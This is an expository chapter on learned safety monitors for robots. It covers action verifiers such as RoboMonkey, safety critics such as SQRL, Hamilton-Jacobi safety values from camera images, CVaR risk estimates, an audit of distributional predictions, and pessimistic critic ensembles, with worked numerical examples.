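A monitor can rescore a plan with its own value estimator. Suppose the planner predicts a value of 24 for taking the road, and the monitor, trained on other trips, predicts 12. At least one estimate is wrong, which is a reason to hold the plan back or recheck it. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, since the planner and monitor may have learned the same mistake.

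The monitor can also check the forecast during the trip. Three minutes into the road route, the robot has collected −3, so the rest of the trip should be worth 27. If the monitor now estimates the rest at 15, the trip is going worse than forecast, perhaps because roadworks block the pavement, and the planner should plan again.

A minimum acceptable value stops plans that are harmless but useless. The value of the fallback is a natural choice for this minimum. If turning back immediately has a value of −3, a plan with a value of −10 isn't worth carrying out. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, but they also work here if people have compared plans with the fallback, because the monitor needs only the difference between the two scores.

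Recent robot systems mostly use value estimates to choose among several sampled actions. *DiVeR* (2026) writes the rule as

a* = the action aᵢ with the highest f(s, aᵢ), for i = 1, …, N,

where f is the learned score and N the number of samples. This rule always selects something, even if every candidate is bad, so it doesn't replace a minimum value. Its success also depends on the candidates, which is why *Beyond Visual Quality* measures separately whether a good one exists and whether the scorer recognises it. If each of two candidates has an independent 50% chance of success, a perfect scorer succeeds 75% of the time, a random choice 50%, and a scorer that always prefers the failure 25%. Adding more candidates raises the ceiling but also gives the scorer more chances to pick one it overrates, a problem that a later section covers.

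### Two robot verifiers

Researchers call a scorer of this kind a verifier. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) presents one for OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The verifier is a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, trained on 20 million comparisons between actions, none of them judged by a person. For each recorded situation, Kwok and colleagues generated several actions and, in each pair, labeled the one closer to the human demonstrator's action as better. They trained the verifier with a modified Bradley-Terry model that also takes into account how much closer that action was. A good action therefore gets a poor label if it differs from the demonstration.

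In use, OpenVLA samples five actions. The system fits a bell curve to their movements, uses a majority vote to set whether the gripper opens or closes, and draws 16 candidates from the curve. The verifier scores them and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. This takes about 0.65 seconds, which may be too slow for tasks that need rapid control.

On a real robot arm with unfamiliar objects and instructions, RoboMonkey succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 35% for OpenVLA alone. Each system made ten attempts at each of four tasks, so the 25-point lead has a standard error of about 11 points. When V-GPS, an earlier value estimator, chose OpenVLA's actions, the success rate was 30%. That is too close to 35% to show that V-GPS did harm, but it also did worse than OpenVLA alone in simulation. RoboMonkey led OpenVLA by 9 points in simulation, though Kwok and colleagues reported the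 best of several sampling settings for each task, which inflates the result somewhat.

Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained much smaller verifiers (under a million parameters) on whether the robot's own past attempts succeeded. Each verifier serves one task and chooses between two candidates. On three real tasks with 50 attempts each, average success rose from 44.7% to 67.3%. Success at placing a soft toy on a plate rose from 64% to 94%. Success on a drawer task rose from 38% to 52%, but that gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

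In simulation, the average success rate rose only from 78.8% to 82.3%. Choosing at random between the two candidates gave 77.5%. A random choice should perform the same as the original policy, so the 1.3-point difference between them is due to chance, and the 3.5-point gain is weak evidence that the verifier helps. The verifier added about 5% to the time per decision. When GPT-5 and GPT-6 chose instead, a typical decision took 28 seconds with GPT-5 and 7 with GPT-6, and the success rate was no higher.

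### Why the average needs a separate risk estimate

Suppose a plan is worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01. Its average value is

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9,

so it beats a plan that is certain to be worth 4.5. If −500 truly expresses how bad the disaster is and the probability is exactly right, someone who cares only about the average should accept this. But the ranking reverses once the probability of disaster exceeds about 1.08%, and few estimators are that precise.

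Records of past trips won't easily show which plan is better. A record of 100 trips with the risky plan has a 37% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the estimator values the plan at 10. With one disaster the estimate is 4.9, and with two it is −0.2. Outcomes vary so much that it takes about 16,000 trips to reduce the standard error to 0.4, the difference in value between the two plans.

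Comparisons can completely hide how bad the disaster is. If people see one outcome of each plan, they will prefer the risky plan in 99 of 100 pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model will score it about 4.6 higher. The difference would be the same if the disaster were a loss of 500 million instead of 500. A verifier trained only on success and failure has a similar problem, because dropping a toy and breaking somebody's hand each count as one failure.

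A hard limit of 0.1% on a separate risk estimate would exclude the risky plan. Younger's planner also separates value from risk. It maximizes predicted rewards plus a terminal value. A second network predicts the distance to the nearest hazard and limits how quickly a plan may reduce that distance. In simulated navigation, the planner broke the safety rules less often than two planners that sampled 128 times as many action sequences, but the difference was not statistically significant.

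## How risk estimators predict failure

To enforce a hard limit on risk, a monitor needs a risk estimate for every proposal while the fallback can still work. An estimator that detects accidents only once they are visible is too late for the monitor to prevent them.

There are two main ways to look further ahead. Safety critics come from reinforcement learning and estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure. Safety values come from control theory and measure whether the robot can still avoid failure.

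### Safety critics

A safety critic learns from records of single steps. Each record contains a state s, an action a, the next state s′ and a failure label I(s), which is 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise. Srinivasan and colleagues chose these labels because people can easily tell that a robot has fallen or dropped something, even when they can't specify in advance which movements will lead to the failure.

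A classifier trained directly on these labels would detect only failures that have already happened. The critic therefore learns by bootstrapping, as many value estimators do, with failure in place of reward:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action the policy takes in s′, and γ is a discount factor. The score is 1 in a failure state and otherwise γ times the expected score one step later. Suppose a walking robot falls 20% of the time after a certain long stride and otherwise walks on safely. With γ = 0.9, the stride scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A step that always leads to this stride scores 0.9 × 0.18 ≈ 0.16, even though nobody labelled that step dangerous.

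The critic's scores depend on the policy that chooses the later actions. Early in training, that policy is close to random, so a safe action is often followed by a dangerous one, and the critic learns to score both as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore collected the critic's training data with a policy that the critic was already filtering. But the early critic rejected most safe actions, so they took the action a′ in the training target from the unfiltered policy.

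In use, the critic filters the policy's actions as described earlier. If every sampled action scores above the limit, the agent takes the one with the lowest score. In the experiments, this action typically steadied the robot but left it unable to earn much reward for the rest of the attempt.

### Two critics from 2020 and a successor

Srinivasan and colleagues called their method Safety Q-functions for RL, or SQRL. The agent first trains where failures are tolerable, then learns a harder task while the critic filters its actions. The researchers tested SQRL on three simulated tasks and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning and four earlier safety methods, including one that constrains expected cost and one that uses an ensemble of critics.

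In the first task, an agent with noisy movements could reach its goal over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a long way round. It fell in 1% of attempts while learning with SQRL. With a limit of 0.05 it went round the pits, and with 0.2 it crossed the bridge. In the second task, a four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, and about three times as often without the critic. In the third, a robot hand had to turn a cube further than in practice. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but ordinary reinforcement learning became better at turning it.

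The other method addresses actions that the agent has hardly tried. The records contain no failures for such an action, so a network may give it a low risk score simply for lack of evidence. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, made the critic err in the other direction. While it learns the recursive target, training also minimizes

α × (average score of recorded actions − average score of actions the current policy would choose),

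where α sets the strength of the correction. This raises the scores of actions that the policy favours but the records lack. Too strong a correction would leave no action below the limit, and the agent would stop. To prevent this, the agent samples 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest score, even if that score is above the limit.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their conservative critic on five simulated tasks. In two, a point and a small car had to cross a maze with traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block, once without toppling it and once without leaving a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. They compared the critic with ordinary reinforcement learning, with and without a penalty of 10 for each failure, a constrained method, and a safety critic built from an ensemble of 20 networks. The conservative critic cut the failure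 rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe methods, with similar or better task rewards. Each result comes from only four training runs.

The constrained method and the ensemble also reached almost zero failures eventually, so the main gain came early in training. Some failures occurred even when the allowed failure rate was set to zero, because the critic was still inaccurate at the start. The average failure rate dropped below the chosen limits after about 500 attempts.

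Later work changed what happens after a veto and where the training data come from. In Recovery RL, when the critic's score is too high, a second policy takes over that is trained only to lower that score. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) keeps this arrangement but trains the critic on records from several environments with different dynamics. It is meant to handle changes such as a fading battery or a worn joint, after which the same states still count as failures but different movements lead to them.

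MESA searches for starting parameters that let the critic adapt to a new environment in a few training steps. Adapting it then takes a set of records from that environment 10 to 100 times smaller than the original sets. Because these sets consist largely of failures, the adapted critic is too cautious at first and becomes less so as the robot gains experience. In five simulated tasks, MESA reduced violations in unfamiliar environments by up to half.

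### The discounting trap

The discount factor γ makes the critic easier to train, but it also means the critic's output is no longer a plain probability of failure. If a crash is certain in k steps, the current action scores γᵏ, because the crash scores 1 and each earlier step multiplies the score by γ. With γ = 0.9, the score is 0.031 from 33 steps away and 0.028 from 34. A monitor with a limit of 0.03 will therefore allow an action that is certain to cause a crash 34 steps later. That action scores almost the same as one with a 3% chance of a crash on the very next step, which scores 0.027.

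This is harmless if the robot can still avoid the failure later. The monitor checks again at every step, and one step later the score is above the limit. At ten decisions per second, 33 steps leave 3.3 seconds, and the delivery robot approaching at 1.5 metres per second needs 1.7 seconds to react and stop.

If a drone sets off with too little charge to return, its risk score can rise too late to save it. Five minutes before the battery runs out, the crash is 3,000 steps away and the risk score is practically zero. By the time the score exceeds the limit, the drone has 3.3 seconds of flight left and nowhere to land.

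A higher discount factor moves the problem further away:

| Discount factor | Limit | Distance from which a certain failure passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 34 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 349 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 3,505 steps |

The values in the top row are SQRL's default settings, which are surprisingly short-sighted for attempts of up to 500 steps. They probably worked because a stumbling robot can often recover its balance within a few steps. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that SQRL keeps the discounted risk below the limit, which doesn't rule out a failure that is certain but many steps away. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that its training data cover everything the agent will meet, and that a safe action always exists.

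Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 can make errors in bootstrapped estimates ten times larger. As described in the section on value estimators, these errors accumulate in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

Bharadhwaj and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 and a much stricter limit for single actions:

limit = (1 − γ) × (χ − f)

χ is the acceptable probability of failure in a whole attempt, and f is the average failure rate in the previous round of training. With χ = 0.03, the limit is at most 0.0003. An action certain to lead to failure 500 steps later, the full length of an attempt, still scores 0.0066 and would be blocked. In theory this avoids the trap, but the network would have to distinguish very small risks accurately. If more than 3% of attempts failed in the previous round, the limit is negative. No valid probability can then pass, so the agent takes the sampled action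 with the lowest score.

### Safety values

The other approach, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, comes from control theory. It is based on the worst moment on the path ahead rather than on probabilities, and it assumes that the robot responds as well as it can from now on. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies it to robots that work from camera images.

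The designer first defines a margin ℓ(s), which is negative if the state s is a failure. For collisions, the margin can be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value V then satisfies

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′)}

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The maximum selects the best response, and the minimum keeps the smallest margin along the way. A negative result means that failure is unavoidable whatever the robot does.

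Suppose the delivery robot has just rolled onto the road and a car is approaching. The robot can stop or keep going. The table below shows how its clearance from the car, in metres, changes under each choice. A negative number means a collision, and the clearance stays constant after the last column.

| Response | Now | One step later | Two steps later | Worst moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
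| Keep going | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

To find the value of keeping going, we work backwards from the last state, which has the value 1.0. The state before it has the value min{0.5, 1.0} = 0.5, and the current state has the value min{2.0, 0.5} = 0.5. The same calculation for stopping gives −0.2. The robot can choose between the two, so the safety value is the higher one, 0.5, and the best response is to keep going.

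A learned estimator runs into trouble with this equation. If a robot stands still with a clearance of 1.0 for ever, the equation becomes V = min{1.0, V}. The correct value 1.0 satisfies it, but so do 0.3 and −5, so training could settle on a wrong answer. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a discounted version from a 2019 paper by Jaime Fisac and others:

V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′)}

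Now only V = 1.0 fits the robot at rest. With γ = 0.9, the values for keeping going are, again from the last state to the first:

- 1.0
- 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5
- 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65

For stopping they are:

- −0.2
- 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.14
- 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × (−0.14) = 0.074

The discounted safety value is 0.65 instead of 0.5 because it also takes into account the comfortable clearance at present. Discounting can also hide an unavoidable collision. If the wheels had locked and the robot could only stop, the discounted value would be 0.074, which is positive even though the car would hit the robot. With γ = 0.99, it would be −0.17, which is correctly negative. A designer can also set the threshold somewhat above zero, which Nakamura and colleagues recommend anyway because of numerical errors and delays.

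### Safety values from camera images

Distance works as a margin for collisions, but many household accidents have no simple formula for a margin. A robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets can't see where the sweets are inside, and nobody has an exact model of how the bag will fold. Nakamura and colleagues replaced both the formula and the model with learned versions.

The first step is to train a world model on recorded images and actions. The model compresses each image into a set of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how these numbers will change after an action. A classifier then assigns a margin to each latent state. Training on images labelled safe or failed pushes the margin above a small positive number for safe images and below the corresponding negative number for failures. Finally, a reinforcement learner uses the world model to compute the safety value and a safety policy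 that tries to keep this value high. The robot doesn't have to cause further accidents in this last step, because all the trial and error happens in the model's predictions.

When running, the monitor applies the switching rule described earlier to the world model's predicted latent state, with the safety policy as the fallback.

#### A car with a known answer

The first test used a simulated car that moved at a constant speed and had to steer around a circular obstacle. The problem is simple enough to solve numerically, so the learned safety values could be compared with the correct ones. The world model learned from 2,000 random drives, recorded as small images along with the car's heading. The learner's practice runs inside the model each started from a recorded image and lasted at most 25 steps, to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the recorded data.

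The image-based monitor misclassified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A monitor given the car's exact position and dynamics misclassified 1.1% as safe and 0.8% as unsafe. The safety policy was then tested from 250 starting positions where a collision was avoidable, and it avoided one from 240 of them using images and from 246 using the exact state.

Nakamura and colleagues also trained a world model on drives that contained no right turns. The monitor then raised false alarms, classifying a state as unsafe whenever only a right turn could save the car. If the training data lacked examples of a hazard instead, the monitor would probably miss that hazard. Nakamura and colleagues stress that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict.

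#### Blocks that may tilt but not fall

In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against contact would have been useless. In one recorded failure of 28 steps, the classifier detected the problem only in the last image, after the blocks had fallen. The safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

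The planner was a learned policy whose reward included a penalty for toppled blocks. Nakamura and colleagues let it act alone, with their filter, and with an SQRL critic that used the same world model and failure classifier. They ran each version from 50 random starting positions:

| Filter | Green block lifted safely | Red block toppled | Task not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
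| SQRL critic, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL critic, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The penalty alone wasn't enough, since more than a third of the runs toppled a block. The latent filter lowered this by 16 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9, so the improvement is likely but not certain. The filter also toppled blocks less often than the SQRL critic, but that difference is too small to distinguish from chance. With its stricter limit, the critic left 70% of runs unfinished, which chance can't explain. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the critic is very sensitive to its limit. But they tested the critic at two limits and their own filter at only one threshold, 0.4, so the table doesn't show how sensitive the filter is.

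#### An open bag of sweets

The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings made with two cameras. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 a person lifted the bag without spilling, and in 150 the person spilled some Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues labelled the visible spills by hand. The resulting filter checked 15 actions a second, with a threshold of 0.3.

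When a person steered the arm and pulled the bag up sharply by its closed end, the filter overrode the movement. When the person swung the bag from side to side, the filter slowed the arm but allowed the general motion. Lifting the bag by its open end never triggered the filter.

The same filter also reduced spills by a policy trained to lift the bag by its closed end. Without the filter, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With it, the policy spilled in 4 of 15, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.03). Three of those four spills were a single Skittle, and the other was 24% of the bag. A second policy, trained on careful demonstrations, spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't noticeably hinder an already competent planner.

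Runs counted only if the robot had grasped the bag, and the filter had learned from the same kind of bag in the same place. A later section covers the filter's performance on other bags. Nakamura and colleagues also note that the filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the safety value can each be wrong. Seo and colleagues added the uncertainty threshold described earlier to catch some of these errors.

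### Likely failure and unavoidable failure

A safety critic usually estimates how likely failure is if the current policy continues, whereas a safety value measures whether the robot can still avoid failure by doing something else. The two can differ widely and both be correct. Suppose a planner steers the delivery robot slowly towards a busy road and never brakes for cars. A critic trained on this planner's behaviour will estimate a high risk while the robot is still ten metres from the kerb, but the safety value will be well above zero because the robot can stop at any time.

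Whether the safety value or the critic's estimate suits a monitor better depends on how the monitor can respond to danger. If it has a reliable fallback, it can let the planner continue until the safety value approaches zero, which keeps interventions rare. If it can only accept or reject a whole trip, the critic's estimate is more useful because it accounts for how the planner will behave along the way. That estimate becomes outdated when engineers replace the planner. The safety value doesn't depend on the planner, so one filter could serve a human operator and two different policies in the Skittles experiment.

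"Can still avoid failure" also means with the best possible response, and the robot's fallback may be worse. In the car experiment, the image-based safety policy crashed from 10 of the 250 positions from which a perfect driver would have escaped. A monitor that waits until the last moment therefore depends on the fallback being as good as the response used to define the safety value.

The comparison is harder when an action's outcome is uncertain. The version for uncertain world models averages the safety value over the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to a state with a value of 0.5 in 99% of cases and to an unavoidable collision with a value of −0.2 in the other 1%. The average is 0.493, so a filter with a threshold of 0.4 would allow the action, although a critic would estimate its risk at about 1%. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using the worst of several sampled outcomes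 or a measure of tail risk, which the next section explains.

The two approaches can also be combined. For the block experiment, Nakamura and colleagues trained the SQRL critic on a policy that always chose the least risky action. The critic's score then estimated the probability of failure under that policy rather than under the planner's own behaviour. The experiment therefore compares two ways of scoring the same effort to avoid failure, and does not test SQRL as Srinivasan and colleagues first ran it.

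### Where the failures come from

Both kinds of estimator need examples of failure, and a robot that works well produces few of them. If only one case in 10,000 is a failure, a classifier that labels every case "safe" is right 99.99% of the time but detects no failures. Nakamura and colleagues address this imbalance by averaging the training error separately over safe and failed images, so that the few failures count as much as the many successes. The resulting margin does not reflect how rare failures are, so it is not a probability of failure.

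Luo and colleagues note that an agent must see many examples of unsafe behaviour to learn to be safe, but the more of them it produces itself, the less safe it has been. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that an agent that starts with no knowledge and receives only a failure signal must fail a few times.

In their car task, Srinivasan and colleagues greatly reduced the number of failures with the conservative critic by giving the agent 1,000 steps marked in advance as inside or outside a trap. Because the car failed only after spending 25 steps in traps, they also tried penalizing each of those steps, which gave the critic a more informative signal before a failure occurred. For real robots, they suggest learning from simulation, slow movement, practice with a person present, or records of past accidents.

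Labels also cover only the harms that somebody thought of. The Skittles filter was trained on spilled sweets, so it does not account for the arm tearing the bag or knocking a glass off the table. Covering such a harm requires new labels and recomputing the safety value.

Records without failures can be misleading. The policy that spilled the Skittles had learned from 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside. Nothing ever fell out, so a critic trained only on these recordings would have rated the grip as safe.

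A working monitor makes the shortage worse, because it prevents the failures it would learn from. Take the monitor from the earlier example, which checks a million proposals, catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and blocks 9,999 harmless ones. The robot carries out the remaining 989,906, and five of them cause harm. The recorded failure rate is about one in 198,000 actions, while the planner's true rate is one in 10,000. Anyone who judged the planner by these records would think it about 20 times safer than it is, and might decide the monitor was no longer needed.

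Retraining the monitor on such records has the same problem. The 95 dangerous proposals are missing because they never ran, so a new estimator may not learn to block them. False alarms are missing for the same reason, so the monitor can go on blocking the same harmless manoeuvre indefinitely.

Engineers can keep old failures in the training data and replay blocked proposals in a simulator. They can also let the agent try actions near the risk limit in a setting where failures do little harm, as SQRL does in its first stage by choosing actions that score just under the limit. But replay needs a simulator or world model that correctly predicts what the blocked action would have done, and a world model trained only on actions the monitor allowed will have had few similar examples to learn from.

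## What the spread of a prediction says about risk and ignorance

A monitor trained on few examples of failure can badly misjudge a risk, and a single risk score doesn't show this. Many systems therefore predict a range of outcomes or compare the predictions of several trained models. A wide spread can mean that the outcome depends on chance or that the monitor had too little training data to predict it.

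### Chance and ignorance

Suppose the delivery robot has used one road crossing ten thousand times, and drivers there stop for it half the time. Nobody can tell whether the next driver will stop, and another ten thousand crossings wouldn't help. This is uncertainty due to chance, or aleatoric uncertainty. Now suppose a new footbridge opens that takes nearly the same time to cross on every trip. The robot has never used it, so its estimators have to extrapolate from other bridges. This is uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, and a few trips would remove most of it.

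If the spread comes from chance, the monitor can only check whether the risk is acceptable. If it comes from ignorance, the robot can take another look, ask a person or choose a familiar route. In the earlier example with three plans, a second look at the road made plan B admissible because it reduced the standard error of the risk estimate, though it could not have reduced the risk itself.

An ensemble can separate the two, provided each of its models predicts both an average outcome μ and a variance σ² around it:

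total variance = average of the σ² + variance of the μ

The first term is the variation that the models expect even if they are right, and the second is their disagreement about the average. Three models might predict these travel times, in minutes:

| Route | Predicted averages | Average of the σ² | Variance of the μ | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar road | 9, 9, 9 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
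| New footbridge | 7, 9, 11 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4.00 |

A monitor that looked only at the total would treat the two routes alike, although more experience would help only with the footbridge.

### The average of the worst outcomes

When chance is the problem, the monitor needs to know how bad the bad outcomes are. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. For a return Z it is

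CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≤ q_α]

where q_α is the α-quantile, the value that the return stays below in a fraction α of cases. For a cost, the worst outcomes are the highest ones, so the average runs over the upper end instead.

The earlier plan that is worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01 had a better average than a plan certain to be worth 4.5. But the worst 5% of its outcomes consist of the 1% with a value of −500 and another 4% with a value of 10, so its CVaR at the 5% level is

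(0.01 × (−500) + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −92,

compared with 4.5 for the certain plan. (When an outcome straddles the boundary, as the value 10 does here, only the part needed to fill up the 5% counts.)

A value estimator that predicts only the average can't supply this number. Distributional reinforcement learning trains a network to predict the whole distribution of returns, usually as a list of quantiles. Training penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 90% quantile of a cost, an estimate that is too low incurs nine times the penalty of one that is too high by the same amount, so the estimate settles where about 10% of the costs lie above it.

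*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses a network that takes any quantile level as input and returns the cost at that level. To estimate the average of the worst 10% of costs, the method samples levels between 0.9 and 1 and averages the network's outputs. Limiting this average is much stricter than limiting the average over all attempts. If the overall average may be at most 25 and costs are never negative, the worst tenth of attempts could average 250 while all the others had zero cost. The method had the lowest cost of those compared in seven of ten simulated tasks.

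Errors matter more further out in the tail. Keswani and colleagues prove that if the quantile estimates have a root mean square error of δ, the error in the CVaR of the worst fraction ε is at most δ/√ε. This bound is 3.2δ for the worst 10% and 10δ for the worst 1%. During training, they adjust the penalty for unsafe behaviour using the costs of recent attempts instead of the network's estimate, so that errors in the estimate don't affect the adjustment.

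A list of quantiles can also miss very rare disasters. With 51 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is near the 1% level. A disaster with a probability of 0.5% falls entirely below that level, so even perfectly accurate quantiles would not reveal it.

### An audit of predicted risk

A network can output a plausible distribution whose spread is unrelated to the real outcomes. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, July 2026) tests for this in trained game-playing agents. It is a single-author preprint, and most of its evidence comes from small games.

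#### How the audit works

The audit looks for states where the network predicts a risk trade-off between the two actions with the highest average returns. Suppose one action always returns 5 and the other returns 3 or 7 with equal probability. A cautious agent would prefer the first, and an agent that cares only about the average would be indifferent. If the second action returned 7 or 9, there would be no trade-off, because it would be better in every case. Prasad measures the size of a trade-off by

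excess gap = average distance between matching quantiles − distance between the averages

In the first case, the matching quantiles are 2 apart (5 and 3, 5 and 7) and the averages are equal, so the excess gap is 2. In the second, the matching quantiles are 2 and 4 apart, for a mean gap of 3. The averages are also 3 apart, so the excess gap is 0.

To find the true distributions, Prasad saved copies of the game at the states to be checked. He then restarted the game 2,000 times for each of the two actions, forced the agent to take that action first, and let it play on as usual. He compared these outcomes with the predictions, and counted a trade-off as confirmed if the real excess gap was larger than sampling noise could explain, or as refuted if the predicted gap was larger than the real outcomes could plausibly support.

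Prasad's first two attempts at the audit gave wrong results. In the first, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so all the restarts from a copy played out identically and every predicted risk looked false. The second attempt fixed this but used only 200 restarts per action and a fixed threshold of 0.05. Two samples from the same distribution differ somewhat, and at this sample size the excess gap between them averaged about 0.07 in one of the game states. As a result, noise alone led the second audit to confirm two thirds of the predicted trade-offs. The final version uses more restarts and estimates the noise separately for each state.

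#### Mostly false trade-offs

Prasad trained 33 agents on simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix, using three methods that represent the distribution of returns differently. He collected 2,000 states for each agent, ranked them by predicted excess gap and checked 49 from all parts of the ranking. The table shows how many of the predicted trade-offs in the top 2% of the ranking the audit refuted:

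| Method | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN (quantiles at fixed levels) | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 (probabilities of fixed returns) | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN (quantiles at any level) | 64% | 79% | 40% |

In the rest of the ranking, the audit refuted between 5% and 20% of predictions. A small predicted gap is hard to refute, so these lower rates don't show that the smaller predictions were more accurate. To allow for this, Prasad shuffled the QR-DQN predictions among each agent's checked states and repeated the test. The audit refuted 81% of the strongest shuffled predictions, compared with 79% of the real ones. The networks were therefore no better than chance at locating trade-offs.

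In a fifth of the top-ranked Breakout states for QR-DQN, the agent could no longer reach the ball, so every continuation gave the same return. The networks still predicted a trade-off between the two actions, with an excess gap of up to 0.44.

The audit confirmed none of the predicted trade-offs in the 1,617 states it checked. That result could also come from an audit that can't detect trade-offs, so Prasad ran it on an environment with known ones. In a corridor of ten steps, the agent chooses at each step between a certain reward of 0.5 and a fair gamble that adds or subtracts a visible amount. The audit confirmed trade-offs in 143 of 147 states (97%), and in the other four the amount at stake was zero. The predicted gaps also correlated with the real ones at 0.92. In a version with much smaller gambles, the audit confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs at every size.

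The controls show that the audit works and that these networks can learn about risk when it is obvious and central to the task, which limits what we can conclude from the games. The three games seem to contain hardly any trade-offs of the size the networks predicted, so the audit mainly measured false alarms. It provides little evidence about how often such a network would miss a real danger.

#### Acting on the predictions

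Prasad also tested whether the predictions help an agent choose the safer action, using the top-ranked states where one of the two actions clearly had the better CVaR for the worst 10% of outcomes. In Breakout, the CVaR predicted by QR-DQN identified the safer action in 81% of 27 states, while the higher predicted average did so in 44%. In Seaquest, the predicted CVaR was right in 34% of 35 states and the average in 63%. In Asterix, the predicted CVaR did about as well as chance. The samples are small, but the results varied by game, and Prasad found no way to tell from the model alone when the predicted CVaR would help.

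The false trade-offs appeared early in training and persisted. In Breakout, the audit refuted 81% of the strongest predictions after half a million steps and 83% after three million, although the agents' scores rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Agents trained the same way from different random starting points also predicted largely different trade-offs. Prasad concludes that the spread comes from the training process, in which each network learns from its own changing predictions. Ranking the states then puts those with the largest errors at the top.

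For a larger network that others had trained on the full Atari games, the audit refuted all 14 top predictions in Breakout but only 2 of 14 in Seaquest, and it again confirmed none. Prasad doesn't count this as an independent replication because the network was trained without the random repetition of actions that he used in testing.

#### Three failed repairs

Prasad tried three remedies, each with three training runs per game:

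- **Risk-sensitive training.** An agent trained to choose actions by their CVaR over the worst 25% of outcomes played well. But the audit refuted 88–98% of its strongest predictions and confirmed none.
- **Ensembling.** Averaging the quantiles of five networks lowered the refuted share from 95% to 81% in Breakout, from 100% to 98% in Seaquest and from 95% to 57% in Asterix. The audit also confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout, but none in the other two games.
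- **Recalibration.** Prasad fitted a correction that maps predicted gaps to real ones on some of the states and applied it to the others. It worked in the corridor. In the games, it passed the audit only by shrinking the strongest predictions to 12–22% of their size, after which the network no longer predicted any real trade-off.

The last result also shows that an estimate can pass a calibration check and still be uninformative. Prasad recommends testing predicted distributions at the decisions that depend on them, as well as on average. That is easy in a game that one can restart thousands of times. A physical robot allows far fewer repetitions, so the noise that made the second audit misleading would be a serious problem.

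### Ensembles and pessimistic critics

The networks in an ensemble usually agree where they have plenty of similar data and differ where they have to extrapolate. A designer can give each network different random starting values, and sometimes a different selection of the data, and measure how much their outputs differ. A monitor can block proposals that produce strong disagreement, or it can act on the worst prediction, which is called pessimistic aggregation.

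Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, used the second approach. Their agent adapts to a new task by using the record of its earlier attempts, without any change to its parameters. It has a safety budget for each attempt, and four critics predict how much further cost each candidate action will lead to. The monitor takes the highest of the four predictions:

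margin = remaining budget − highest predicted cost

If the margin is negative, the monitor multiplies the action's weight by e^margin, which makes the agent less likely to choose the action but doesn't forbid it. Suppose 5 units of budget remain and the critics predict costs of 3, 4, 4 and 7. The average prediction, 4.5, is within the budget, but the highest leaves a margin of −2, so the action keeps 14% of its weight. In practice, Kwon and colleagues multiply the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the environment, before comparing it with the prediction, which undoes some of the pessimism. With a factor of 1.25, the action would keep 47% of its weight.

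Using the highest of several critics' cost predictions adds more caution the more the critics disagree. If four critics' errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the highest prediction is on average about one standard deviation too high. But if all four underestimate a cost by 3, the highest prediction is also 3 too low.

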